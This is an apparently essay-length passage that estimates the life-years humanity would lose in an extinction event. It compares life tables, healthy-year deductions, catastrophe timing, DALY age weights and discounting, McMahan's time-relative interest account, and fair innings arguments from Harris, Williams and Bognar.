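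An obvious objection to using the reference table is that most people would not have lived to 92. If a catastrophe kills a woman of 30, the table counts 62 years of life lost. But if the catastrophe never happened and she died of heart disease at 78, health agencies would attribute the years from 78 to 92, at least 14 of them, to heart disease. Preventing the catastrophe would save her 48 years of life, and the other 14 would be lost either way.

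This objection seems decisive if the question is how many years the catastrophe would take from people. The case for equality does not require the reference table either. The world table also treats everyone of the same age alike, whether they live in Lagos or Tokyo, and its total is within a few per cent of the one from country tables. What the reference table does offer is comparability. WHO counts the years lost to heart disease or malaria against its own reference table, so anyone who sets an extinction toll beside those statistics should use the larger total. (The same goes for values per death that health funders derive from such tables.)

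### Years of life or years of health

The totals so far include years that people would have spent in poor health. Healthy life expectancy gives an idea of how much to deduct for them.

*Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) subtracts healthy life expectancy from total life expectancy. In 2023 the gap at birth was 10.7 years (95 per cent uncertainty interval 8.2 to 13.7), or 14.5 per cent of the average life, up from 8.8 years in 1990. It is widest in high-income countries, at 12.7 years, mainly because people there live longer. Much of the gap comes from conditions that rarely kill, such as back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss.

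Taking 14.5 per cent off 372 billion leaves 318 billion healthy years. This deduction is too small, because 14.5 per cent is an average over a whole life, and many people now alive are already past their mostly healthy youth. GeoRank reproduces a WHO estimate that people who reach 60 can expect 14 more healthy years, while the 2026 table gives them 21.7 more years of life. The figures are for different years, but they suggest that the deduction for illness at that age should be about a third.

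Subtracting the full 10.7 years from everyone would leave 283 billion healthy years, which is too low because older people have already lived through some of their years of illness. The previous total is too high, so the true figure must be between the two, and 300 billion, or about 36 healthy years per person, is a reasonable estimate. The uncertainty interval for the 10.7-year gap would widen the range further.

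Whether to make this deduction for poor health is a moral question, because it implies that killing a person with a disability does less harm than killing a healthy person of the same age, which many people reject. It also makes the total harder to compare with official DALYs, which make no such deduction for people who die. Comparing a health-adjusted extinction toll with unadjusted deaths from malaria would make extinction look about a fifth less bad than it should.

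### A later date

If the catastrophe comes t years from now and only people already alive count, the loss is smaller. With l(x) again for the share of newborns who survive to age x, it is

L(t) = Σ N(x) × [l(x + t) / l(x)] × e(x + t).

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that someone now aged x is still alive at time t. The last term is the number of years that survivor would have left. At t = 0, the fraction is 1 and the formula gives the present total.

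For a catastrophe in 2046, the calculation for four ages looks like this.

| Age in 2026 | Chance of being alive in 2046 | Years left to a survivor | Expected years lost | Years lost if it happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 48.0 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| 30 | 94.9% | 30.0 | 28.5 | 48.0 |
| 50 | 79.7% | 14.5 | 11.6 | 30.0 |
| 70 | 25.8% | 4.5 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

The 10-year-old and the 30-year-old each lose nearly twenty fewer years, because they will almost certainly have lived through those years before the catastrophe. The 70-year-old loses only 13.3 fewer years, but that is over 90 per cent of her remaining life expectancy.

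Applying the formula to every age group in the 2026 population gives 220 billion life-years, or 59 per cent of the present figure. About 6.8 billion of today's people would still be alive, with an average of 32.4 years left, and 1.5 billion would already have died. People now under 20 would account for 57 per cent of the loss, compared with 48 per cent if the catastrophe happened this year.

There is a simple rule for how fast the total falls. Multiplying l(x + t) by e(x + t) gives the area under the survival curve to the right of age x + t. When t rises by a small amount, that area loses a thin strip of height l(x + t). Therefore

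rate of change of L(t) = − Σ N(x) × l(x + t) / l(x),

and the sum on the right is the number of today's people who are still alive at time t. Each of them uses up one year of life per year. The loss falls by 8.3 billion life-years a year at first, and by 6.8 billion a year after two decades. After ten years it is 292 billion, and after fifty years only about 63 billion. (None of this involves discounting, which would reduce the totals further.)

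Most risk estimates cover a period rather than a single year. If the catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the next twenty years, the average loss would be about 293 billion years of life, almost the same as for a catastrophe exactly ten years away. If the risk were spread evenly over the next hundred years, the average would be just over 100 billion. Multiplying a probability of extinction this century by the full 372 billion therefore overstates the expected loss to people now alive by a factor of about 3.5, unless most of the risk comes early.

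Falling death rates increase the loss by a larger proportion if the catastrophe comes later. If rates decline by 1 per cent a year, a catastrophe in 2046 would take about 255 billion years of life instead of 220 billion. Nearly all of the extra years come after 2046, since most people alive today would survive until then even if death rates did not fall. The increase of about 35 billion is therefore almost as large as it would be for a catastrophe today, but it is added to a much smaller total.

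If everyone alive at the time counts, however, the total would be slightly higher in 2046 than it is now. Suppose that births stay at about 130 million a year and death rates stay at their 2026 levels. By 2046, the population would include 2.5 billion people not yet born today, with 167 billion years left between them. Together with the survivors of today's population, there would be 9.3 billion people with 387 billion years left. The average would fall to 41.7 years because the population would be older, but the increase in the number of people would more than offset this.

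The number of births is uncertain, but it affects the total less than the choice of whether to count the children at all. Each reduction of 10 million in annual births would lower the 2046 total by about 13 billion years, so even 100 million births a year would leave it close to 350 billion. Leaving out everyone born after 2026 lowers it by 167 billion. Postponing the catastrophe by twenty years therefore hardly changes the number of years lost on a wider person-affecting view, which counts these children, but the postponement alone avoids two-fifths of the loss on the narrow view, which leaves them out.

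### The variants compared

Except where noted in the table, each row changes one thing and keeps the world table for 2026. The effects cannot simply be added together. For example, a reference table already has very low death rates, so adding the gain from falling mortality to it would make no sense.

| Variant | People killed (billions) | Years each | Total (billions) | Change from 372 billion |
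|---|---|---|---|---|
| World period table, catastrophe in 2026 | 8.3 | 44.8 | 372 | – |
| Separate table for each country | 8.3 | 43.6 | about 362 | −3% |
| Death rates falling by 1% a year | 8.3 | 49.1 | about 408 | +10% |
| Country tables and falling death rates | 8.3 | 48 | about 400 | +7% |
| WHO reference table | 8.3 | at least 57.7 | at least 479 | at least +29% |
| Healthy years only | 8.3 | 36 | about 300 | −19% |
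| In 2036, people alive now | 7.6 | 38.3 | 292 | −21% |
| In 2046, people alive now | 6.8 | 32.4 | 220 | −41% |
| In 2046, people alive now, death rates falling by 1% a year | 6.9 | 37 | about 255 | −31% |
| In 2046, everyone alive then | 9.3 | 41.7 | about 387 | +4% |
| In 2076, people alive now | 3.6 | 17.4 | 63 | −83% |

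## Should every death, or every year, count the same

Adding up the years people have left gives every year the same weight, whoever would have lived it and at whatever age. That is a moral choice, and there are two common alternatives. One is to count each death equally, however old the person was. The other is age-weighting, which counts a year for more or less according to the age at which someone lives it, as the original DALY did. On the 2026 world table, the three rules give these losses for a child, a young adult and an old person:

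| Age at death | Counting deaths | Counting years | Age-weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 71 | 82 |
| 30 | 1 | 48 | 50 |
| 80 | 1 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Average over everyone alive | 1 | 44.8 | 46.5 |

If every death counts the same, the 80-year-old's death is as bad as the 5-year-old's. If every year counts the same, the child's death is about eight times as bad, and with the age weights, it is twenty times as bad.

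When everyone dies, the 8.3 billion deaths are simply multiplied by 1, 44.8 or 46.5, depending on the rule. Two projects that would reduce the risk of the same catastrophe therefore rank in the same order under all three rules. The ranking can change only when a project to prevent extinction is compared with one that addresses a cause of death affecting a different mix of ages.

Extinction looks worse relative to heart disease when we count years of life instead of deaths, because heart disease mostly kills old people. On WHO's figures for 2023, extinction would cause as many deaths as ischaemic heart disease does in about 870 years, but as many lost years of life, counted on WHO's reference table, as the disease does in about 2,300 years. The comparison goes the other way for diseases that kill small children. Preventing the deaths of 1,000 five-year-olds is worth as much as preventing 1,000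 extinction deaths if every death counts the same, but as much as preventing 1,600 if every year does.

### Deaths against years

Environmental and transport agencies have often counted lives saved, while life-years have been preferred in medicine, vaccination and disease screening, according to a report quoted in *Valuing “Lives Saved” vs. “Life-Years Saved”* (2008).

American regulators put a dollar figure on each death that a rule would prevent, known as the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $610 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they are together paying $6.1 million to prevent one expected death. That was roughly the official figure when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004), in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay*, argued that the government should count life-years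 instead. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. The point of a safety rule is to make people's lives go better.
2. No rule prevents death for good. What it gives people is more time.
3. Other things being equal, more time does a person more good than less, so saving a young person does more good than saving an old one.
4. The government should therefore value the years a rule adds.
5. This does not discriminate against the old, because every old person was once young and the young will grow old if they are lucky.

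The second premise is hard to deny, and it is a serious problem for counting only deaths. Under that approach, a treatment that kept a dying man alive for one more week would count as much as a vaccine that gave a child another seventy years. A fixed value per death also values some people's years much more than others'. At $6.1 million per death, each remaining year of life is worth about $86,000 for the 5-year-old in the table and $718,000 for the 80-year-old.

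Opponents say that counting years undervalues the old. If preventing the death of someone with 40 years left is worth $6.1 million, each year is worth $152,500, and preventing the death of an 80-year-old is worth only $1.3 million. In the early 2000s, the Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing a death 37 per cent less for people over 70 in one of its analyses of an air pollution plan. Counting years strictly would have cut the value by over 60 per cent at age 70. Critics called the agency's adjustment the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it in May 2003 after groups representing older people protested.

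Public anger doesn't show that the agency was wrong, but the critics have two better arguments. The first is that a person's claim to protection doesn't shrink with her life expectancy. An old woman's remaining years are all she has, and she may want to go on living as much as anyone else does. The second is based on willingness to pay, which Sunstein thinks should be the starting point for pricing a life-year. If a 75-year-old would pay as much as a 40-year-old to avoid the same risk, she values each of her remaining years more highly, and a single price per year misrepresents her preferences.

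The argument about money weakens the case for giving all years the same price more than the case for counting years. The argument from equality is more serious, and Sunstein's fifth premise answers only part of it. A policy that favours the young treats people equally over whole lives if it stays in place for a lifetime, but someone who was already 80 when it began would lose out without ever having benefited. Still, anyone who argues from equality has to explain why one extra week should count for as much as seventy years, and I know of no way to do that without bringing the length of life back in.

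The objection that counting years of life discriminates against older people has little force when the count only measures the toll of extinction, because the same event kills young and old and nobody has to choose between them. The objection matters more when a funder has to choose between preventing extinction and, say, treating heart disease.

### Why years are worth counting at all

Sunstein's case is about people who already exist. Health agencies also use DALYs to plan decades ahead, and the Lancet Commission on 21st-Century Global Threats to Health intends to use them for threats that include human extinction. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) examines three possible reasons to minimise DALYs, which have very different implications when everyone might die.

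The most natural reason to avert DALYs is that doing so makes particular people healthier than they would otherwise have been. Campbell objects that large policies change who is born. During the Zika epidemic, for instance, health agencies advised couples to delay pregnancy. This prevented cases of microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is underdeveloped, but no child became healthier, because couples who waited had different children. Similarly, work done now to prevent an extinction a century away may benefit nobody who would have existed without that work.

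Another reason is that averting DALYs brings the world closer to an ideal in which everyone lives to an advanced age in good health. Campbell points out that this reasoning could make extinction preferable to survival, because everyone who is born and falls short of the ideal adds to the total shortfall. With the WHO reference table as the ideal, the death of everyone alive in 2026 would leave a shortfall of about 479 billion years. If humanity survived and death rates stayed the same, the people now alive would still fall short by about 107 billion years. Each year's 130 million newborns, with a life expectancy of 73.8 instead of the ideal 92, would add another 2.4 billion. Survival would therefore produce the larger shortfall after about 160 years of births.

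Campbell thinks the Commission should adopt the simpler aim of maximizing healthy years of life, whoever lives them. This aim makes preventing extinction valuable, but it also counts creating a new healthy person as a health benefit, which many people reject.

The reason based on benefits to particular people is enough when the toll includes only people now alive. They already exist, so no policy can replace them with somebody else, and preventing the catastrophe gives each of them more life.

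### The age weights in the original DALY

The first Global Burden of Disease study, which covered 1990, did not count all years equally. It gave a year lived at age x the weight

w(x) = C × x × e^(−βx), with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04.

The factor x makes the weight rise from zero at birth, and the exponential factor eventually lowers it. The weight peaks at x = 1/β, or age 25, when a year counts as 1.52 years. According to *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), edited by Lopez, Mathers and colleagues, the weight is above 1 between the ages of 8.4 and 54.2. It is 0.68 at age 5, 1.50 at 30 and 0.54 at 80.

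The curve's shape depends on β, which the researchers chose so that the weights would resemble the pattern in surveys of public preferences. Setting β at 0.03 would move the peak to age 33 and lower it to 1.29, with weights above 1 from age 14.9 to 63.0. The researchers set the constant C so that the weights would not change the world total of DALYs, and it has no ethical meaning.

To find the loss from one death, add up the weights over the years the person would have lived. For someone who dies at age a and would otherwise have been expected to die at age b, this gives

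weighted years lost = (C / β²) × [(1 + βa) e^(−βa) − (1 + βb) e^(−βb)].

A newborn on the 2026 world table has a = 0 and b = 73.8, so the bracket is 1 − 0.206. Multiplying it by C / β², which is 103.6, gives a loss of 82 weighted years, compared with 74 unweighted. A 30-year-old, who can expect to die at 78.0, loses 50 weighted years, compared with 48 unweighted. A 60-year-old, who can expect to die at 81.7, loses 15 weighted years, compared with 22 unweighted.

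Age weights increase the newborn's loss even though they give a year of infancy almost no weight, because a baby who dies also loses the years from age 8 to 54, each of which counts for more than one year. They therefore make illness in childhood count for less but death in childhood count for more. On the 2026 table, they raise the loss for everyone under about 34 and lower it for everyone older.

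Weighting the years lost by every age group in the world this way gives 386 billion weighted years, or 46.5 per person, which is 4 per cent more than the unweighted total. People under 20 would account for 53 per cent of the loss instead of 48, and people aged 65 and over for less than 2 per cent instead of 3.

Even the 4 per cent comes mostly from placing every death at the expected age, when some people would have died sooner and others later. Weighting each future year by the chance of being alive in it brings the total down to about 373 billion, almost exactly the unweighted figure. The extra weight on young adulthood and the reduced weight on old age happen to cancel out for the world's present population.

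Age weights don't cancel out for particular diseases. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* reports that people aged 60 and over bear 21 per cent of the disease burden in low- and middle-income countries without age weights and 13 per cent with them, using a 3 per cent discount rate in both cases. The book found no large changes in the ranking of diseases. But Arnesen and Kapiriri (2004), in *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, showed that changing the age weights, disability weights and discount rate could reverse the ranking of two conditions.

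### The case for the weights, and why they went

The economist and physician Christopher Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, defended the age weights by arguing that the young and the elderly depend on adults. When a mother of 30 dies, her children and perhaps her parents lose the person who looked after them, so a year of her life matters to more people than a year of theirs. Many surveys also found that the public values a year in young adulthood above a year in early childhood or old age, although the size of the difference varied between surveys.

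In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson rejected age weights, called their implications unacceptable, and held that a year of life has equal value at any age. If a year counts for more because other people rely on the person living it, it is hard to see why only age should matter. Nurses support more people than most 30-year-olds do, and some 30-year-olds support nobody. The same reasoning would give a health agency a reason to count a nurse's death more heavily than an unemployed bachelor's, which hardly anyone would want.

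Murray and his colleague Arnab Acharya replied that age differs from occupation because everyone potentially passes through every age. Giving more weight to the years around 25 treats nobody worse over a whole life, whereas giving more weight to nurses would permanently favour one group over another. This answers the charge of unfairness well, and it resembles Sunstein's fifth premise, but it doesn't show that the weights belong in a measure of health. A parent's death may well harm other people more than a child's does, but those other people suffer the extra harm, and it may not be a loss of health.

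*Burden of disease in Thailand*, a study of changes between 1999 and 2004, followed most of the global study's methods but gave every age equal weight because "children and older people should not be valued less than adults". The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study later dropped both the age weights and the discount. After consulting philosophers and economists, its researchers decided that the DALY should measure lost health and leave wider social values to the people who use it. Anand and Hanson's criticisms seem to have influenced the change.

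Murray's defence is much weaker in an extinction, because the 30-year-old mother's children die with her and nobody is left who needs her care. The catastrophe also destroys the good she would have done for them, but that good consists in her children living longer and better lives, and the total already includes all the years they would have lived. Giving her years extra weight for that good would count some of the same loss twice.

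Murray's argument about dependants does apply if some people survive. A catastrophe that killed half the world at random would leave many orphans, and a measure that ignored them would miss much of the harm. Someone might also think that years around 25 are better to live than years around 80. This would justify some age weights even in an extinction, since it has nothing to do with dependants. But it is a different claim from Murray's and would need its own evidence.

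### The 3 per cent discount

The original DALY also discounted the future. A year of life lost t years after the death counted as e^(−0.03t) of a year, so a year lost half a century later counted for only 22 per cent. For someone with L years left, the discounted loss is

(1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03.

Discounting future years of life at 3% a year limits the loss from any one death to 33.3 years, however long the person would have lived. It cuts the loss for a newborn from 73.8 years to 29.7, but for an 80-year-old only from 8.5 to 7.5.

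| Age at death | Undiscounted, equal weights | Age weights only | Discount only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 82 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| 30 | 48.0 | 50 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 15 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Average over everyone alive | 44.8 | 46.5 | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| World total (billions) | 372 | 386 | 191 | 210 |

(All the weighted and discounted figures place each death at the expected age.)

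The discount roughly halves the world total, from 372 billion years to 191 billion, a far larger effect than that of the age weights. It also narrows the difference between ages. A newborn loses about 50 per cent more than a 30-year-old without the discount, but only 17 per cent more with it. People under 20 account for 40 per cent of the discounted total.

Economists discount money because it can earn interest, but a year of life cannot be invested. Murray and Acharya thought the strongest argument for discounting health was a paradox about research and the eradication of diseases. Wiping out a disease benefits every later generation. Without a discount, those benefits add up without limit, so a health service would have to put its whole budget into eradication and research and let its present patients die. Discounting prevents this, so that one generation does not have to sacrifice itself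 for all the others. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* notes that the argument does not imply that future health is worth less.

The paradox cannot arise for a toll that counts only people now alive. Nearly all their remaining years would be over within a century, so no endless stream of benefits can outweigh the present. Discounting would therefore need another justification, such as the view that people's own future years matter less to them the further away they are. A 3 per cent rate implies that people's sixties are worth less than a third of their twenties, but few people would say that at 20.

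The date of health statistics still matters when comparing them with an extinction toll, because burden-of-disease figures from before 2010 usually include the discount, and often the age weights too. Comparing those older figures with 372 billion undiscounted years would make extinction look about twice as bad as it should.

### How bad it is for a newborn to die

All the rules that count years treat a newborn's death as worse than a 20-year-old's, or about as bad. But *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* cites evidence that the public values a 20-year-old's life about four times as much as a newborn's.

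Counting every lost year in full follows from deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, calls this perhaps the standard view and contrasts it with two others. One is Epicureanism, which holds that death is not bad for the person who dies. On this view, the total loss to those who die would be zero for extinction, apart from any suffering before death, and the same would be true for malaria.

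The other alternative is the time-relative interest account, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan developed. It holds that a person's stake in the future depends on how closely she is connected to the person who will live it. A 20-year-old has plans, memories and a character that will carry over into later life. A newborn has little connection to the adult she would become, since she has no plans and will remember nothing of this time. Death takes as much future from her as deprivationists say, but she has only a weak interest in that future when she dies.

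If s(t) is the strength of the tie to the self t years from now, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is

∫ s(t) dt, taken over the years the person would have lived.

If s is 1 for every remaining year, this is the number of years left. If a newborn's ties to all her later years had a strength of 0.2, her 73.8 years would count as about 15, less than the 21.7 years of a 60-year-old whose ties have a strength of 1.

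Deprivationists can reply that someone can suffer a loss that doesn't matter to them at the time. A baby robbed of an inheritance has lost a fortune, although she has no idea what money is. McMahan's defenders would say that this example depends on the baby growing up to miss the money, which a baby who dies cannot do.

A harder case for the account is an illness in infancy that causes severe pain at 40. The baby's tie to that 40-year-old is as weak as her tie to any other adult she might become, so the account seems to give her little reason to want the illness cured. Yet almost everyone thinks doctors should cure it. The usual answer is that the pain will happen to an adult with a strong interest in avoiding it, so we should act for the sake of that later interest. This avoids an absurd conclusion, but it requires us to count the child's future interests if she will live and ignore them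 if she will die, which looks suspicious to anyone who does not already accept the account.

The account also raises a difficulty about adults. A woman of 20 may have little in common with herself at 80, so if weak ties reduce what a baby loses, they should also reduce what the woman loses in her distant years. If ties weaken at a steady 3 per cent a year, the formula for s(t) becomes the old DALY discount, and the average loss falls from 44.8 years to 23. People who use the account generally apply it only to small children. That fits common intuitions about whose death is worst, but the theory includes no age above which weak ties stop mattering.

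There is also no agreed way to measure the strength of the ties. In a first attempt that Plant describes as crude, he and his colleagues at the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, calculated the value of preventing the death of a child under five. It was worth as much as doubling 154 people's consumption for a year on deprivationism, and 33 people's on the time-relative interest account.

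The dispute about infants makes little difference to the world total. About 130 million people are in their first year of life, and leaving them out would remove less than 10 billion of the 372 billion years, or under 3 per cent. Counting each death under the age of five at 33/154 of its full value would lower the total by 37 billion years, or 10 per cent, to 335 billion. The difference would be large only if psychological ties grew much more slowly. If they rose steadily from nothing at birth to full strength at 20, the total would be about 280 billion years, a quarter lower.

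The same cut has a far larger effect on the comparison with other causes. Most people who die of malaria are under five, and the cut would remove nearly four-fifths of the value of preventing such a child's death, but only a tenth of the value of preventing an extinction. Relative to saving small children from malaria, preventing extinction would therefore be worth about four times as much as when every year counts equally. Funders such as GiveWell, which sets its own weights for deaths at different ages, have to take a position on this.

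## The fair innings argument

Unlike counting years of life, with or without age weights, the fair innings argument depends on how many years a person has already lived, not how many she has left. (In cricket, an innings is a player's turn to bat.) Its supporters hold that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, so people who have not had one should take priority over people who have.

The philosopher Greg Bognar (2015), in *Fair Innings*, imagines one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70. The drug would give either patient ten more years in good health. Counting life-years gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but a supporter of fair innings would treat the 20-year-old. The age weights in the original DALY would also favour her, but only because other people depend on young adults. A supporter of fair innings would favour her because she has had less life, and by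 the same reasoning would give babies the strongest claim.

### A threshold at 70

In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) approached the fair innings argument as a critic of using age to decide whom to save. He argues that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life equally, and that hardly anyone knows how long that will be. In his view, if fire trapped a class of students and there was time to rescue only twenty, it would be invidious to shout "youngest first". It would also be wrong to pass over a cancer patient because she had only six months to live, since that would make one misfortune the reason for inflicting another.

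Harris allows one exception. He takes 70 years as a fair share of life, and people who die earlier suffer the injustice of missing part of it. Those who reach 70 have had what they were entitled to, and their later years are a bonus that they may have to give up so that someone else can reach 70. Two people under 70 have equal claims, even if one is 20 and the other 50. Harris calls the rule a "counsel of despair", to be used only when it is impossible to save everyone.

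### Weights that change gradually

In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the economist Alan Williams put the idea in a form that a health service could calculate. He describes four features of a fair innings: it concerns outcomes, covers a person's whole life, expresses an aversion to inequality, and can be quantified. A health service would compare a person's expected lifetime with a norm and give more weight to benefits for people expected to fall short of it. Williams treats age at death as only a first approximation, because the quality of a life matters as well as its length. He concludes that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

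Bognar drops the threshold and gives priority to whoever has lived the fewest years. His view is a form of prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Davies (2016) explains in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims* that Bognar treats years of life as the relevant good, so each year a person has lived slightly weakens her claim to another. Older people can still take priority if they would gain much more time, or if there are many more of them.

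Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. They pass each person's lifetime well-being through a function g that rises ever more slowly, so that an extra unit adds less to the total if it goes to someone who already has a lot. There are two ways to handle uncertainty:

- ex ante: add up g(expected lifetime well-being) over everyone;
- ex post: add up the expected value of g(lifetime well-being).

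Suppose a life has at most three periods, each worth 1. A younger patient has lived one period and an older patient two, and a drug would give either of them one more. Under the ex post formula, saving the younger patient adds g(2) − g(1), and saving the older one adds g(3) − g(2). If g is the square root, those gains are 0.41 and 0.32. Adler and colleagues prove that both formulas favour the younger of two otherwise identical people whenever she would gain at least as much as the older one. Cost-benefit analysis based on willingness to pay can favour the older person even when the younger would gain more.

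They also applied the formulas to American incomes and survival rates, using functions in which a parameter γ sets how much priority the worse off get. With γ = 1, the value of saving someone fell with age but hardly varied with income. By contrast, willingness to pay was generally over twenty times higher near the top of the income distribution than near the bottom.

For a calculation in years, it is simplest to let well-being equal years lived and use the square root, which corresponds to a mild γ of 0.5. A life of y years is then worth

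√(70 × y),

a scale on which 70 years count as 70. A year lived at age y counts for about ½ × √(70 / y), which is 1.9 at age 5, 0.76 at 30 and 0.5 at 70. In Bognar's case the 20-year-old's ten years are worth 8.4 and the 70-year-old's are worth 4.8. The older patient would need almost 18 extra years to have an equal claim.

### Hard cases

| Choice | Plain life-years | Strict threshold at 70 | Square-root weights |
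|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 69 or 71, ten more years each | Equal | The 69-year-old | The 69-year-old, by 1% |
| Aged 25 with one year to live, or 71 with ten | The 71-year-old, 10 to 1 | The 25-year-old | The 71-year-old, 6 to 1 |
| Aged 30 in Nigeria or in Japan | Japan, 56 to 37 | Equal | Japan, 32 to 23 |

A strict threshold gives a 69-year-old complete priority over a 71-year-old, which is hard to defend. Harris avoids this by leaving "old age" vague. His rule applies only if reasonable people would have no doubt that one candidate is nearing old age and the other is not. Here both are old, so he would choose between them at random.

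The threshold and the gradual weights lead to different results for the 25-year-old with a year to live. Harris would save her, because the very old and the terminally ill both have little time left but only the old have had their innings. He would also give her the same chance as a healthy 25-year-old. With square-root weights, her one year counts for far less than the 71-year-old's ten. Even with γ = 2, the stronger of the two settings that Adler and colleagues used, the 71-year-old's ten years count for slightly more. Whether that result is a fault depends on how much one thinks an extra year can make up for a short life.

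The choice of norm matters a great deal for a group with low life expectancy. According to INED, life expectancy at birth is about 64 years in Africa and 80 in Europe. If each continent's own figure set the norm, a 66-year-old would have had a fair innings in Africa but not in Europe, and high mortality would reduce the number of years people were entitled to. Harris accepts that ideas of premature death may vary between societies, so his version could lead to this result, which a single worldwide norm would avoid.

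However, a single norm does not guarantee extra help for people who die young. The 30-year-old in Nigeria can expect to die at 67 and the one in Japan at 86, yet the square-root weights still favour the person in Japan, who has more years to gain. Adler and colleagues show that under the ex post formula, other things being equal, a better chance of survival in later life always raises the value of saving someone now. Under the ex ante formula, whether it does so depends on how strong the priority for the worse off is. Someone who supports fair innings out of concern for disadvantaged groups would need either the ex ante formula with a strong priority or Williams's direct comparison of each person's expected lifetime with a norm.

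### Objections and replies

Harris himself raises the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same place on a dialysis programme, the younger can say that 40 years seems to her a fair innings. A 20-year-old could say the same about 30, and so on until the threshold falls towards zero. One reply is that a fair innings is the time it takes to get what life has to offer. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner allowed four minutes is treated no more fairly than one allowed three. Harris thinks this reply has some force, but he admits that people value the distance they cover as well as finishing, so 40 years is better than 30.

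That admission seems to favour Bognar, who needs no threshold, and public opinion seems to favour him too. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, asks whether to save a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, each of whom would live another 20 years. Harris would treat them equally, but people strongly favoured the younger patient in a survey on ventilators that Savulescu and his colleagues ran. Savulescu notes that some societies, including those of East Asia, do not share this preference for the young. Davies adds that respondents may assume the older patient has also enjoyed more opportunity and welfare, so they might not be responding to age itself.

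The same preference for saving people who have had shorter lives, with square-root weights, makes a newborn's death about twice as bad as a 20-year-old's. The evidence on public attitudes mentioned earlier strongly suggests that people consider the 20-year-old's death worse. Savulescu cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought an adolescent's death worse than a baby's because it wastes the plans, hopes and affection already invested in her life. A supporter of fair innings could give infants' deaths less weight, but would have to justify this with some other theory.

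Another objection is that the argument amounts to discrimination. Wareham, an ethicist quoted in InSight+'s *The ethics of ageing*, says that nobody would accept such treatment of a racial, cultural or gender group. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Italian doctors proposed age limits for ventilators, and the public response was hostile. Savulescu describes the proposal as a use of Harris's argument. Bognár gives the usual reply in *Életkor, demográfia és igazságosság* (2021, in Hungarian), which is that age is unlike race because the same person can gain from an age rule at one time of life and lose by it at another. Sunstein defended life-years in the same way, but the reply again doesn't work for people who are already old when the rule begins.

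The philosopher Gosseries points out that age is also an imperfect guide to what someone has had from life. A woman of 72 who has spent most of her life ill and poor has had a long life but arguably not a fair innings. A simple age threshold can't allow for this, but Williams can by adjusting for quality of life, and Adler and colleagues do so by giving more weight to people whose past incomes were low.

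The charge that fair innings neglects the old is partly about whether to compare people's whole lives or how they fare at particular times. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie, whose work Davies discusses, imagines two groups who live equally long. One prospers while the other suffers, and halfway through their lives they change places. Their lives are equally good overall, yet something seems unjust throughout. McKerlie therefore gives weight to how badly off people are at particular times, which often favours the elderly because they are more likely to be ill or poor. This is a good reason to fund pain relief and social care for people over 70, but it has less bearing on life-saving treatment. Davies thinks two patients who will each die without treatment are plausibly equally badly off at that moment, so priority can still depend on how long each has lived.

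### Applying it to a toll of everyone

Harris would use his threshold only to choose between people, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to choose between. On his view, all 8.3 billion victims who wanted to live would suffer the same injustice, and those under 70 would also suffer the injustice of missing a fair innings. Like age weights, the fair innings argument therefore matters only when the catastrophe is compared with other causes of death.

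For that comparison, one can measure how far each victim falls short of 70:

shortfall = Σ N(x) × (70 − x), taken over ages below 70.

Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reproduces the UN's population figures by age group for 2026. If the average age in each group is its midpoint, the 642 million children under five are on average 67.5 years short of 70, or 43.4 billion years altogether. The 296 million people aged 65 to 69 are on average 2.5 years short, or 0.7 billion years altogether. The world total is 301 billion years, or 36.2 per person. The 584 million people aged 70 and over, 7 per cent of the population, add nothing to this total.

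Harris would not accept that last figure as a measure of harm. He quotes a scheme by a doctor, Donald Gould, that counted only deaths in Denmark between the ages of 1 and 70 and left no money for prolonging the life of a sick man of 82. Harris objected that if treatment could give a 70-year-old five more years, those years were still a gain. A person with a shortfall of zero has no unmet entitlement, but she may still lose a great deal by dying.

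The shortfall of 301 billion years is larger than the number of years before 70 that the catastrophe would take away, because it is calculated as if everyone under 70 would otherwise reach that age. On the 2026 world table, about 6 billion of those 7.7 billion people would, and the other 1.7 billion would die earlier even without the catastrophe. Allowing for those deaths reduces the figure to about 280 billion years. The other 92 billion of the 372 billion years lost in total would have come after people's 70th birthdays.

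The choice of threshold matters more. Savulescu suggests that a fair innings might now be 80 or 85. A threshold of 80 raises the shortfall to 380 billion years, more than the total number of years people have left. The share of people who add nothing to the shortfall drops to 2 per cent.

The square-root weights need no cut-off. If a person aged a can expect to die at age b, her loss is

√(70 × b) − √(70 × a).

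For a 30-year-old, who can expect to die at 78, this is 73.9 − 45.8, or about 28. The same calculation for every age group gives a world total of 237 billion weighted years. (Placing each death at the expected age overstates this by roughly 1 per cent.)

| Age at death | Years left | Years short of 70 | Square-root years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 65 | 54 |
| 30 | 48 | 40 | 28 |
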